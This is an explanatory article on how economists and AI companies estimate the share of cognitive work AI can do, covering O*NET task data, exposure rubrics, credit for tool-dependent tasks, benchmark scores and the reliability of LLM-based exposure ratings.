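# Estimating the Share of Human Cognitive Work That AI Can Perform

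## What does it mean to say AI can do a given share of cognitive work?

Cognitive work is work whose essential steps are handling information, judging, deciding and communicating, rather than physical action. Accountants and lawyers spend most of their day on it, and nurses and electricians spend part of theirs. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do some of this work. Economists, AI companies and forecasters have tried to express how much as a single percentage.

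Published percentages vary widely. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) that an LLM on its own could significantly speed up about 15% of the tasks US workers do. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that use of its model Claude covered 33% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives that model a score of 84.9% on GDPval, a test in which graders compare AI output with a professional's across 44 occupations. But according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the same model scored only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, and the best model scored 15.8%.

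These figures could all be correct, because they measure different things. Some measure whether AI could save a worker time, others whether people use it, and others whether its output compares well with a professional's on a particular set of tasks. Comparing the figures requires knowing what each is a percentage of.

### O*NET, the usual list of tasks

Many of the estimates use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which breaks each occupation into task statements of about a sentence each. Gambling cage workers, for instance, "cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons". Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, count 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs in version 30.2. The number of tasks changes slightly as the department revises its lists. Eloundou and colleagues had 19,265 tasks from version 27.2, and O*NET's *Task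 Statements* file for version 31.0 has 18,838 rows. Some papers give 1,016 occupations, a count that includes those with a title in O*NET but no task statements.

The practice of dividing jobs into tasks comes from labour economics, where David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks and complement them in non-routine analytical and interpersonal ones.

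Each task statement belongs to only one occupation, which makes it hard to compare a cashier with a bookkeeper. O*NET therefore also groups tasks under a hierarchy of broader work activities. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists 2,087 detailed activities at the lowest level. Each falls under one of 332 intermediate activities, and each of those falls under one generalized activity. The detailed activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both cashing checks in a casino and some of the work of online merchants. A researcher can rate activities instead of tasks, which requires far fewer judgements but lumps together work that may differ a good deal.

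O*NET also records how much each task matters to the job. Workers and occupational experts rate tasks for relevance, importance and frequency, and the *Task Ratings* file has these ratings for 911 occupations. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0; all others are "supplemental". The *Task Categories* table lists seven frequency levels, from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more".

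The ratings don't measure how long tasks take. A task done every hour may take one minute, while a task done once a year may take a month. Estimating the share of working *time* that AI could take over therefore requires a separate estimate of the hours spent on each task.

### The formula and the choices inside it

Nearly every estimate is a weighted average. Give each task *i* a weight *w* for how much it counts and a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how far AI can do it. Then:

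share = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

For a single occupation, the weights might be hours per week. For a whole economy, one multiplies those hours by the number of people in each occupation. Mouchel and colleagues use this formula with estimated shares of working time as weights and with scores of 1, ½ or 0, but they caution that the result is not the share of an occupation that AI will automate. The formula also fits tests on real work. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, all weighted equally and scored 1 or 0.

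The arithmetic is trivial. The disagreement comes from what people put into it, starting with the list of tasks.

O*NET's task file doesn't mark which tasks are cognitive, so each researcher has to decide. Many tasks are partly cognitive and partly manual. Acute care nurses, for example, "set up, operate, or monitor invasive equipment", where the monitoring is largely judgement and the setting up is largely manual. Eloundou and colleagues avoid the problem by using all tasks, including physical ones, as their denominator, so their 15% is a share of all tasks, not of cognitive work. If, for illustration, half of all tasks were cognitive and the whole 15% were among them, the same finding would be 30% of cognitive tasks.

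Other researchers narrow the list, sometimes by a criterion close to what they want to measure. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to screen the O*NET tasks and kept those where it estimated that an LLM would save at least 10% of the time. They then tested 41 models on more than 6,000 of these tasks. The screen had removed the purely physical part of a mechanic's job and left work that an LLM could address in text. The AI output was usable without edits 69.0% of the time in installation, maintenance and repair and only 49.8% of the time in law, but this doesn't show that LLMs are better at a mechanic's whole job than at a lawyer's. The screen could also remove wholly cognitive tasks that GPT-4 rated as unsuited to an LLM, and the success rate on the remaining tasks would then be too high as an estimate for cognitive work in general.

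Next comes the bar that the AI has to clear. The same study gives an unusually clean view of how much this matters, because people with experience of the work rated each output on a scale from 1 to 9, and the researchers could move the bar without changing anything else:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful; needs substantial or complete rework |
| 4–6 | Useful, but only after a person edits it |
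| 7 | Usable as delivered, minimally sufficient |
| 8 | Usable as delivered, as good as an average worker's |
| 9 | Usable as delivered, better than an average worker's |

With the bar at 7, the models passed 60% of the time. At 8 they passed 49.7% of the time, and at 9 only 27%. So one set of outputs supports "AI can do most of these tasks" and "AI can do about a quarter of them", and both statements are accurate. (These are averages over all 41 models, old and new. The newest did better.)

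Saving time is a different kind of standard. Suppose a report takes four hours to write, and an AI draft takes one hour to correct. The AI has cut the time by three quarters, easily enough to count as a large speed-up, but its draft would fail any test that requires a finished report.

The share of work an AI can do depends as much on its tools as on its intelligence. When Eloundou and colleagues added software built on top of the LLM, their estimate rose from 15% to between 47% and 56%. Some of that software did not exist yet, so how much to count the speed-ups that depend on it is a matter of judgment. They usually give them half credit. Mouchel and colleagues took the same ratings, varied only the credit for tool-dependent tasks, and counted the US workers in occupations with a total score above 0.5. They found 5.5 million workers with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1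 million with full credit. Tests on real work also require someone to choose the AI's tools. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gives each model a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project.

The remaining choice is how to weight the tasks. Counting every task equally is simple, but it treats a task that takes all morning the same as one that takes five minutes. Researchers also weight tasks by whether they are core or supplemental to an occupation, by estimated hours, by employment or by wages. Weighting by wages gives a share of total wages, which may be what an economist wants, and it counts an hour of a surgeon's time as much as several hours of a receptionist's.

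### Exposure, performance, use and worthwhile automation

Even with all these choices settled, the score *s* can stand for four quite different things.

**Exposure** is a judgement that AI could speed up or assist a task by a stated amount. Eloundou and colleagues set that amount at halving the time the task takes, at equal quality. People or language models make the judgement by reading the task statement; nobody does the task. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* says exposure scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture". That is a little harsh, since a judgement can be well informed, but it is right that a high exposure score does not show that any AI has done the task successfully.

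**Tested performance** is the rate at which actual AI output passes when a separate grader assesses it. This evidence is firmer but narrower in scope. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three such tests, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that even high scores would not imply end-to-end automation of a profession, because the test tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. People doing a job spend much of their effort finding out what the task is.

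**Actual use** is the share of work in which people employ AI. It can be lower than exposure for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies. Eloundou and colleagues rate this task as fully exposed, but Anthropic had seen no use of Claude for it. The company suggests that such gaps generally arise from legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human verification. People also use AI for tasks rated as not exposed, which made up about 3% of the Claude usage in Anthropic's data. This makes sense because people will use a tool even if it saves them only a tenth of their time.

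**Economically worthwhile automation** is the share of work that would cost less to give to AI than to pay a person for, after counting software, checking and mistakes. It is the hardest of the four to measure, and a pass rate alone doesn't show how much work AI would do for less money. Epoch AI values the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index at more than $140,000 together, or a little under $600 each on average. The Center for AI Safety allowed its best performer, Anthropic's Fable 5, up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the full allowance, then at a success rate of 15.8% each acceptable deliverable would cost roughly $950 in AI fees. That is more than the average project is worth, and the client would still have to check which deliverables were acceptable. The true cost could be much lower, because the allowance is a ceiling and a sensible client would send the AI only the projects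 it could probably manage.

### One job, four percentages

In an invented example, a lease administrator at a small property company spends a 40-hour week on four tasks: summarising leases (12 hours), reconciling rent payments (10), negotiating with tenants (12) and inspecting empty flats (6). The example also assumes the following facts.

A chatbot on its own can halve the time it takes to summarise a lease. In tests, 75% of its summaries are usable as delivered. The administrator uses it for half of the summarising hours. Standard leases take up 4 of the 12 hours, and a quick check is enough for their summaries. Checking the other summaries properly takes as long as writing them by hand.

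AI could halve the time spent reconciling payments too, but only with a link to the company's accounting system, so this task gets half credit for exposure. In a test where the examiners supply the records, the AI gets 60% of reconciliations right. The company has not bought the link, which costs $20,000 a year and would save at most 6 hours a week. Over a 50-week year, that is 300 hours, worth $12,000 at $40 an hour.

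The AI falls well short of halving the time negotiations take, and it fails every mock negotiation. The administrator still asks it for help with wording in a quarter of the negotiating hours. The AI doesn't help with inspections at all.

| Task | Hours | Exposure | Tested performance | Actual use | Worthwhile automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising leases | 12 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
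| Reconciling payments | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiating | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Inspecting flats | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share of the week** | **40** | **42.5%** | **37.5%** | **22.5%** | **10%** |

For example, the exposure figure is (12 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) / 40. All four percentages describe the same person, week and AI.

The quantity in one column need not be part of the quantity in the column before it. Use is more than double worthwhile automation here because it counts the hours in which the administrator turned to the AI, not the hours saved. In a firm slow to adopt AI, use would be smaller than worthwhile automation. The worthwhile share also depends on more than the AI. If the company employed two lease administrators, one link to the accounting system could serve both and save $24,000 a year, more than its price. The worthwhile share of each administrator's week would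 then rise from 10% to 25%, even with the same model and the same test scores.

The earlier choices also affect the results. If we exclude the inspections as non-cognitive work, the four figures become 50%, 44%, 26% and 12%. If we keep the inspections and change only the credit for software the company does not have, exposure is 30% with no credit and 55% with full credit.

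## How do exposure rubrics turn job descriptions into percentages?

An exposure rubric is a set of written rules for judging whether AI could speed up a piece of work, based on a description of it. Raters only read these descriptions, so a small team can cover every occupation in a country. The resulting percentage depends heavily on the wording of the rules.

### Rating occupations, then activities

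*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a widely cited early estimate, rated whole occupations and put about 47% of US employment at risk of computerisation. According to slides by Osborne, he and Frey labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used those labels to classify the rest. Their statistical model for this second step gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation.

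In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne argued that computers could already take over almost any task, given enough data, unless it required complex perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence. They expected those three obstacles to last another decade or two. Dishwashers need little social intelligence, so Frey and Osborne considered them easier to replace than public relations specialists.

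Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues listed dishwashers among 34 occupations with no exposed tasks at all, while their human raters gave public relations specialists a score of 80.6%. Frey and Osborne had robots in mind as well as software, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But the reversal is a warning about how quickly an expert view of what computers can't do may go out of date. (Their 47% is a share of jobs. Its match with the 47% of tasks in the later study is a coincidence.)

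A single rating per occupation also hides the differences between the tasks within it. In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) therefore used crowd workers' ratings of 2,069 of O\*NET's detailed work activities. The workers rated each activity against 23 statements about what makes work suitable for machine learning, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One criterion was whether people can measure the actions and results of a task well enough for a machine to learn how they are connected. The average score was 3.47 out of 5. Among occupations, massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78, and concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9. Few if any occupations consisted entirely of suitable tasks, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that firms would redesign jobs more than eliminate them.

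A score of 3.47 out of 5 is not a share of work, however. The researchers could count the tasks that scored above the 90th percentile, but that would always be a tenth of tasks, no matter how good machine learning is. They would have needed a fixed cutoff score to get a meaningful percentage.

### The halving test

Daniel Rock, one of the three, then worked with Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin on a rubric that had one. In their rubric, a rater imagines a worker of average expertise who has a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful LLM. The LLM can take in about 2,000 words at a time and has no information about the past year. The rater then decides whether access to the LLM would at least halve the time the worker needs to do a task at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that an LLM had helped.

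The rater puts each task in one of four classes:

| Class | Condition | Example in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The LLM can't halve the time, or the task needs a lot of human interaction | Repairing products after an inspection |
| E1 | The LLM alone can halve the time | Using theoretical expertise to create new computing technology |
| E2 | The LLM alone can't, but software built on top of it could | Negotiating purchases or contracts |
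| E3 | The LLM could save significant time together with a system that reads and creates images | Reading text from PDFs |

The researchers merged E3 with E2 in their analysis. Tasks in both classes are exposed only if the worker has more than a chatbot, so the term "tool-dependent" covers both.

The rubric's examples show how generous the test can be. Inventing new computing technology gets the E1 label because a model can learn the theory in training and the relevant principles fit into a text prompt. Those facts suggest that an LLM could take part in the work, but they are weak evidence that the LLM of 2023 could halve the time a research scientist needs to invent something.

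E2 also covers quite different kinds of obstacles. Searching a company's documents requires someone to write a program. Negotiating a contract through an LLM requires the other side to agree to negotiate that way, and according to the rubric's explanation, many people would have to accept the new tools. Prescribing allergy medication is in E2 because a human still has to make the final decision, and no software would change that.

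The authors call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because raters could understand it easily, and partly because they guessed that real savings would be smaller than the rated ones. The threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. A task AI could shorten by 45% isn't counted, and one it could shorten by 95% counts the same as one it could shorten by 50%.

Humans and GPT-4 both applied the rubric. The human raters were the researchers, who labelled the clearly physical activities, and contractors with experience of reviewing model outputs for OpenAI. They rated O\*NET's detailed activities but only some of the tasks, and mostly didn't know which occupation an activity came from. GPT-4 rated every task and was told which occupation it belonged to. The researchers adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a sample of human ones, so the two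 sets are not fully independent, though they still often differ on individual tasks.

### Three totals from one set of labels

A label is not yet a number. A task in E0 scores 0 and a task in E1 scores 1, but a tool-dependent task could reasonably score anything in between. Eloundou and colleagues reported three versions, which they named with Greek letters:

| Credit for tool-dependent tasks | Human raters | GPT-4 |
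|---|---|---|
| None (α) | 15% | 14% |
| Half (β) | 31% | 35% |
| Full (ζ) | 47% | 56% |

The human raters put 15% of tasks in E1 and 32% in the tool-dependent classes, so half credit for the latter gives 15 + 32/2 = 31%. The table also shows that the study's range of 47% to 56% for LLMs with added software runs from the human raters' figure to GPT-4's, so it is not a margin of error. Both figures give the tool-dependent classes full credit, which the study describes as an upper bound.

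"GPTs are GPTs" scored each occupation by averaging its tasks, in most analyses counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones. It then counted the people employed in occupations above a given score. With half credit for tool-dependent tasks, about 80% of US workers were in occupations scoring at least 10%, and 19% were in occupations scoring at least 50%. An occupation with no directly exposed tasks can score 10% if 20% of its tasks are tool-dependent, so the score is only loosely the percentage of tasks exposed.

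The 19% depends heavily on how much credit the rubric gives to tasks that need additional software built on an LLM. On the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to an LLM alone, while up to 49% did with full credit. Eloundou and colleagues dropped the middle figure from the abstract of the version *Science* published in 2024, and gave only the low and high figures, 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs.

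Much of this uncertainty is about cognitive work. Moving from no credit to full credit raised the human raters' average from 23% to 70% in occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree, but only from 5% to 15% in those that require no formal qualification. The credit matters less where a chatbot can already do much of the job. Interpreters and translators scored 76.5% with no credit and 82.4% with half credit, which implies about 88% with full credit.

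### A rubric for the agents of 2026

Raters in 2023 had to imagine an LLM that is now badly out of date. It could not search the internet or summarise long documents, and the rubric listed both as abilities that extra software might one day add. Yet economists were still using the 2023 scores for employment analysis in 2026.

Mouchel and colleagues kept the halving test and the four classes but changed the AI system. Their raters imagine the most capable chatbot of 2026, working as an agent. It can plan, browse the web, fill in forms, edit spreadsheets and manage email. It can also use the worker's password to reach a company's internal systems through a browser, but it has no custom software connecting it to the company's databases. Many tasks that needed an added tool in 2023 could therefore be in E1. E2 is for tasks whose main obstacle is, for example, compliance rules or the need for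 long-term monitoring or reliable access to internal databases.

Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate each task. For each task, a model receives up to five passages from a collection of about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts, so that it can draw on more than its training data. It also receives six survey results about the occupation, such as how often workers talk face to face.

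The model then applies a bottleneck rule. It splits the task into two to five subtasks, labels each, and gives the whole task the label of the subtask that takes up most of the worker's time. For example, one model labeled sales managers' monitoring of customer preferences E2, on the grounds that AI could run surveys and do the initial analysis but the main bottleneck was bringing together data from internal systems. It labeled neuropsychologists' counseling of patients and families E0 because being there in person dominates the task.

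The rule prevents a small amount of paperwork from making a physical task look exposed, but it also excludes real savings of less than half. For example, the task of preparing and delivering chemistry lectures scores low, even though AI can help with the preparation.

The researchers average the seven models' scores, giving tool-dependent tasks half credit as before. They also publish a calibrated version, which weights the models so that the combined scores more closely fit records of Claude use.

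GPT-4 had labelled 13.5% of tasks E1, meaning a chatbot alone could help with them, and 41.4% tool-dependent, meaning they would need software that nobody has built. Six of the seven newer models put more than 13.5% of tasks in E1, but none put more than 24% in the tool-dependent classes.

Better AI can explain only part of this. Lawyers' preparation of legal briefs and market researchers' analysis of competitors both moved up from E2 to E1, which makes sense for an agent that can browse and write. But in the calibrated version, only 18% of the tasks that GPT-4 had labelled E2 rose to E1, while 41% fell to E0, including presenting cases to juries and negotiating collective bargaining agreements. Those tasks fell because the raters were stricter, since AI did not get worse at them between 2023 and 2026.

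A comparison within the study points the same way. When the seven models used the 2026 rubric without the passages, the survey results and the bottleneck rule, their average task score was 0.465, a third higher than the 0.348 of the 2023 labels. With all three added, it fell to 0.311. The new rubric and new models together therefore raised the estimate, and the three additions more than cancelled the increase. The researchers added and removed the three as a block, so it is not yet known whether the evidence or the bottleneck rule lowered the score.

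Some occupations' scores changed a lot in the calibrated version. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, which is hard to believe given how well software now transcribes speech. The low score may reflect how the raters treat live, in-person work more than what AI can do.

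### What the credit does to the count of exposed workers

Mouchel and colleagues counted exposed workers using both their own labels and the 2023 labels, at five values of the credit. The table shows how many million US workers, out of about 131 million, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit | 2023 labels | Re-estimate | Re-estimate, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
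| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Under the 2023 labels, the highest count is more than 13 times the lowest. Under the uncalibrated re-estimate, it is 3.5 times the lowest.

Suppose 10% of an occupation's work is directly exposed, 70% is tool-dependent and 20% is not exposed. Its score is 0.10 with no credit, 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.45 with half credit, and 0.80 with full credit. It crosses the 0.5 line when the credit reaches about 0.57, and everyone who works in it joins the count at once. This is why the number of workers counted is more sensitive to the credit than average exposure is. Under the 2023 labels, raising the credit from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the average worker's exposure from about 35% to about 45%, but moves another 25 million people over the line.

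Average exposure is easier to reason about, because it rises in a straight line:

- 2023 labels: 14.6% + credit × 41.1%
- Re-estimate, uncalibrated: 22.6% + credit × 16.5%

The two lines cross at a credit of about one third. Someone who gives tool-dependent tasks no credit will find that exposure has risen by more than half since 2023, from 14.6% to 22.6%. Someone who gives them full credit will find that it has fallen by almost a third, from 55.7% to 39.1%. Even the direction of the change therefore depends on the credit. (And since the raters changed along with the AI, neither comparison is a clean measure of progress.)

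### Why no data can fix the credit

Some tasks are ones a chatbot could speed up only with software that no one has written yet. How much these tasks should add to the "exposure" total depends on what researchers want the total to describe. Researchers would still have to make that choice even if they had tested every task and knew exactly which ones need the extra software and which ones a chatbot can speed up on its own.

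A manager who wants to know how many employees a chatbot could help this afternoon should give no credit for tasks that depend on software not yet built. An official planning training courses for the next ten years might give them nearly full credit, because most of the useful software could exist by then. Both could accept every task label and still publish very different percentages. Mouchel and colleagues therefore call the credit a normative choice, and recommend that anyone offering an index for policy use report the results under several values.

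This argument applies to exposure in general, but it is weaker for a specific question. If the question is what share of tasks AI will be able to speed up by 2030, the credit becomes the probability that someone will have built the necessary software by then and that it works. That estimate can be wrong, and data on past software projects could improve it. But Eloundou and colleagues meant their half credit to reflect the additional investment that tools require, and did not base it on such a forecast. A forecaster would also be unlikely to use one probability for every task, since the same class includes searching documents and negotiating contracts.

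The credit that best matches current AI use depends on which labels one starts from. Mouchel and colleagues report how closely occupation scores follow Claude use at each of the five credits. The correlation is highest at 0.5 for the 2023 labels, at 0 for the uncalibrated re-estimate and at 0.25 for the calibrated one. Even for a given set of labels, this credit would be best only for predicting current use, which can't include the use of software that doesn't exist yet.

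### A British version

Researchers outside the US have had to adapt the rubric to other data. In *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) built an index from Britain's Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers say how important each of up to 44 general activities is in their own job. The activities include writing short documents, spotting problems and carrying heavy objects. Because each worker's answers set the weights, two people with the same job title can have different scores, which is impossible with O\*NET's single list of tasks per occupation.

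They lowered the rubric's threshold from a 50% time saving to 25%, but counted only savings beyond what workers can already achieve with existing productivity tools. For example, a spreadsheet already adds up a column instantly, so using an LLM to do the same counts as no saving.

They also told the rating model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to assign a probability to each of the four classes. "Problem solving", for example, covers many things, and only some of them suit an LLM. If the model gives it a 40% chance of E1, 30% of E2 and 30% of E0, its score with half credit for E2 is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. A rater who had to choose one class would probably choose E1, and the score would be 1.

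Finally, the model read a short description of each of 25 groups of occupations and rated the 44 activities separately for each group, because an activity such as selling involves different work for a software developer than for a plumber.

With half credit, the average British job scored 0.40, and 13% of jobs scored above 0.5. The equivalent share of US workers under GPT-4's 2023 labels is 28%. The lower British figure doesn't show that British jobs are less exposed, because averaging probabilities over broad activities pulls scores towards the middle. Information technology professionals, the most exposed group in Britain, scored 0.518, while GPT-4 gave American mathematicians a 1.

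When Henseke and colleagues applied the original American rubric to the British activities, average exposure rose to 0.54, even though that rubric requires twice the time saving and so would be expected to give a lower estimate. They suggest that forcing each task into one class and ignoring the occupation may inflate the result. The original rubric was also worse at predicting which workers said they used AI. So the form of the judgement seems to matter at least as much as the time-saving threshold, which is the part of the definition people usually quote.

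The lower bar does change how much time saving an exposed task implies. In the average British job, 26% of the work was directly exposed and 27% was tool-dependent. If AI saved exactly a quarter of the time on exposed work, the worker would save about 6% of the week with existing software, or 13% if all the missing software existed. An exposure score of 40% is compatible with either saving.

Henseke and colleagues also tried to estimate the credit from their survey, by finding the value that best predicted who used AI at work. That value was 0.24, about half the usual 0.5. But among workers left out of the estimation, 0.24 predicted AI use no better than 0.5 did, and they kept 0.5. With 0.24, the average British job would have been about 32% exposed instead of 40%.

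## How far can exposure ratings be trusted?

An exposure score is a judgement about time savings that usually nobody has measured. Mouchel and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes such a score therefore has to show that it has construct validity, meaning that it measures the thing it is named after.

A valid exposure score would be about the same no matter who applied the rubric. It would also agree with other measures of exposure, differ from measures of other things, and predict the outcomes that exposure should affect. Existing scores do much better on these checks when used to rank occupations than when used to estimate what share of work AI can speed up.

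### One rubric, several raters

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, apply the 2023 rubric to the same tasks. According to a summary in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference, and the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the task labels. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the share of occupations at high risk varied even more, from 3% to 51%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower.

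These figures suggest that the models differ mainly in how generous they are. The highest and lowest average scores differ by 0.37. Two models' scores for one task can differ by at most 1, so this pair must have labelled at least 37% of tasks differently. They also labelled at most 43% differently, because every pair of models agreed on at least 57% of tasks. The stricter model can therefore have given the higher score on only about 3% of tasks, so the more generous model scored higher in nearly all their disagreements.

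*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It looks for a common factor behind six sets of occupation scores. Four of the sets came from LLMs using the 2023 rubric, and a fifth was an older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, built from the abilities each occupation needs. Each of these five had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with a single factor, which implies that any two of them correlate at roughly 0.8 or more. This result is hard to reconcile with Yin's statement, quoted in the Northwestern article, that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other".

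Differences between raters can still change a study's conclusions. Yin, Vu and Persico used the scores to estimate how employment had changed in more exposed occupations and places. For individuals, the size of the estimate varied 2.4-fold depending on the rater. For counties, it ranged from significantly negative to positive but statistically insignificant. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) overstates this as one model predicting employment losses and another predicting gains, since the positive estimate could easily be zero. When Ogut and Yin put all the scores on a common scale, the five similar measures gave employment estimates in a fairly narrow range, between −0.197 and −0.262.

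Defenders of LLM ratings can also attribute disagreement between models to the rubric. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink wrote a much more detailed rubric for a related question, how feasible it is to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback. A rater first decides whether the task needs a physical body. If it doesn't, the rater scores it from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how easily someone can verify the result. Three models' occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 and had similar averages of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100.

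This is encouraging, but some of the agreement comes from easy cases. The main rater gave 43.9% of tasks a zero for being physical, and models rarely differ on whether a task like bricklaying is physical. The correlation for individual tasks, which also includes those zeros, was lower, at 0.87 to 0.90.

Another remedy is to combine several raters. Let E be an occupation's true exposure, scaled to have a variance of 1, and let β be the strength of its association with an outcome Y, such as employment. Split the raters into two groups and average the scores within each, so that M₁ = c₁E + noise and M₂ = c₂E + noise. The unknown numbers c₁ and c₂ describe how strongly each group's scores respond to true exposure. If the noise in one group is unrelated to the noise in the other and to Y, then:

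cov(Y, M₁) × cov(Y, M₂) / cov(M₁, M₂) = (βc₁ × βc₂) / (c₁c₂) = β²

The unknown numbers cancel, and Ogut and Yin built their method on this idea, allowing for raters whose scores don't rise in a straight line with exposure. Their combined estimate was −0.239, with a range of −0.419 to −0.064 from sampling error. The remaining differences between raters added far less uncertainty.

The method depends on raters making different mistakes. If they share some, cov(M₁, M₂) is too large and the estimate shrinks towards zero. LLMs learn from much the same text, so shared mistakes are likely. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models from three companies rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. They acknowledge that their checks can't identify a bias common to all nine.

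Yin, Vu and Persico raise the more basic objection that asking an LLM how much LLMs can do is circular. Human raters are the obvious alternative, but in 2023 they were guessing too. Their totals were close to GPT-4's, but this is little reassurance because the two sets of ratings were not fully independent.

These problems are tolerable for an economist who needs to know which occupations are more exposed than others. They are much worse for estimating what share of work AI can speed up, because that share is the average score, which changes most from one rater to the next.

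### Agreement between measures

Researchers have also measured exposure without this rubric. In 2026 Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab compared seven leading measures and found that they agreed least on the most exposed occupations, according to *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026). Those are the occupations that people planning retraining programmes most want to identify.

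Some of this pattern would appear even if every measure were equally accurate for all occupations. Suppose true exposure has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across all occupations, and each measure adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two measures would then correlate at 25² / (25² + 10²) = 0.86. Among the most exposed occupations, true exposure might have a standard deviation of only 8 points, and the same errors would reduce the correlation to 8² / (8² + 10²) = 0.39.

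The measures may therefore agree closely overall mainly because they all distinguish office jobs from manual ones. That agreement gives little reason to trust any of them on whether paralegals are more exposed than market researchers.

Older measures agree even less. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Frank, Ahn and Moro, which found that scores from the previous decade correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with one another. A combination of five scores predicted unemployment risk much better than any one alone. However, the five included Frey and Osborne's ratings, which covered robots as well as software. Two scores can both be right and still disagree because they describe different technologies.

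The clearest outlier is a measure that Michael Webb published in 2020. Webb compared the text of AI patents with descriptions of what workers do, so an occupation scores highly if its tasks resemble patented inventions. It was the sixth measure in Ogut and Yin's analysis, where it correlated with the common factor at only 0.07. Its employment estimate was slightly positive (+0.023), while the other five estimates were negative.

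Ogut and Yin concluded that Webb's measure captures something else and left it out of their combined estimate. They set the rule for excluding measures before looking at the employment results, which is good practice. But measures chosen because they share a factor will naturally agree with each other.

This matters for studies that repeat an analysis with several scores, as the think tank EIG did in *AI and Jobs* (2025). EIG argued that consistent findings across five measures gave its results added weight. They add some, but if the measures largely share one factor, using all five is closer to repeating one test than to running five independent ones.

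### Exposure or cognitive content?

The common factor may not be exposure to AI. Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that two of the most cited scores largely re-label the cognitive content of jobs. Across 773 occupations, the Felten index correlates at 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and at −0.91 with an index of manual ability. For GPT-4's 2023 scores, the correlations are 0.70 and −0.83. Both scores correlate at most modestly with how routine the work is, so the overlap is specifically with how cognitive it is.

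If Rai is right, exposure scores are weak evidence of the share of *cognitive* work that AI can speed up. For example, a rubric that gave every cognitive task a 1 and every manual task a 0 would produce an exposure share equal to the share of work that is cognitive, regardless of how capable the AI was.

Some overlap is unavoidable. LLMs process information, so any accurate measure of what they can speed up will give higher scores to jobs that consist of processing information. A correlation of 0.70 also leaves about half the variation in GPT-4's scores unexplained (1 − 0.70² = 0.51).

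Rai's own results on wages suggest that the scores measure something besides cognitive content. More exposed occupations pay better on average, but among occupations with similar cognitive content, the more exposed ones pay worse. If the scores reflected only cognitive content, they would have no association with pay in that second comparison. Perhaps they also distinguish clerical work from other desk work, which would be useful information. But exposure and cognitive content are so closely related that it is risky to read much into the association that remains after controlling for cognitive content.

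The same adjustment almost eliminated a much-cited pattern in which wages in exposed and less exposed occupations diverged before ChatGPT. Rai's result suggests that this pattern mostly reflected a difference between cognitive and manual jobs, although it had looked like evidence that the scores predicted the effects of AI.

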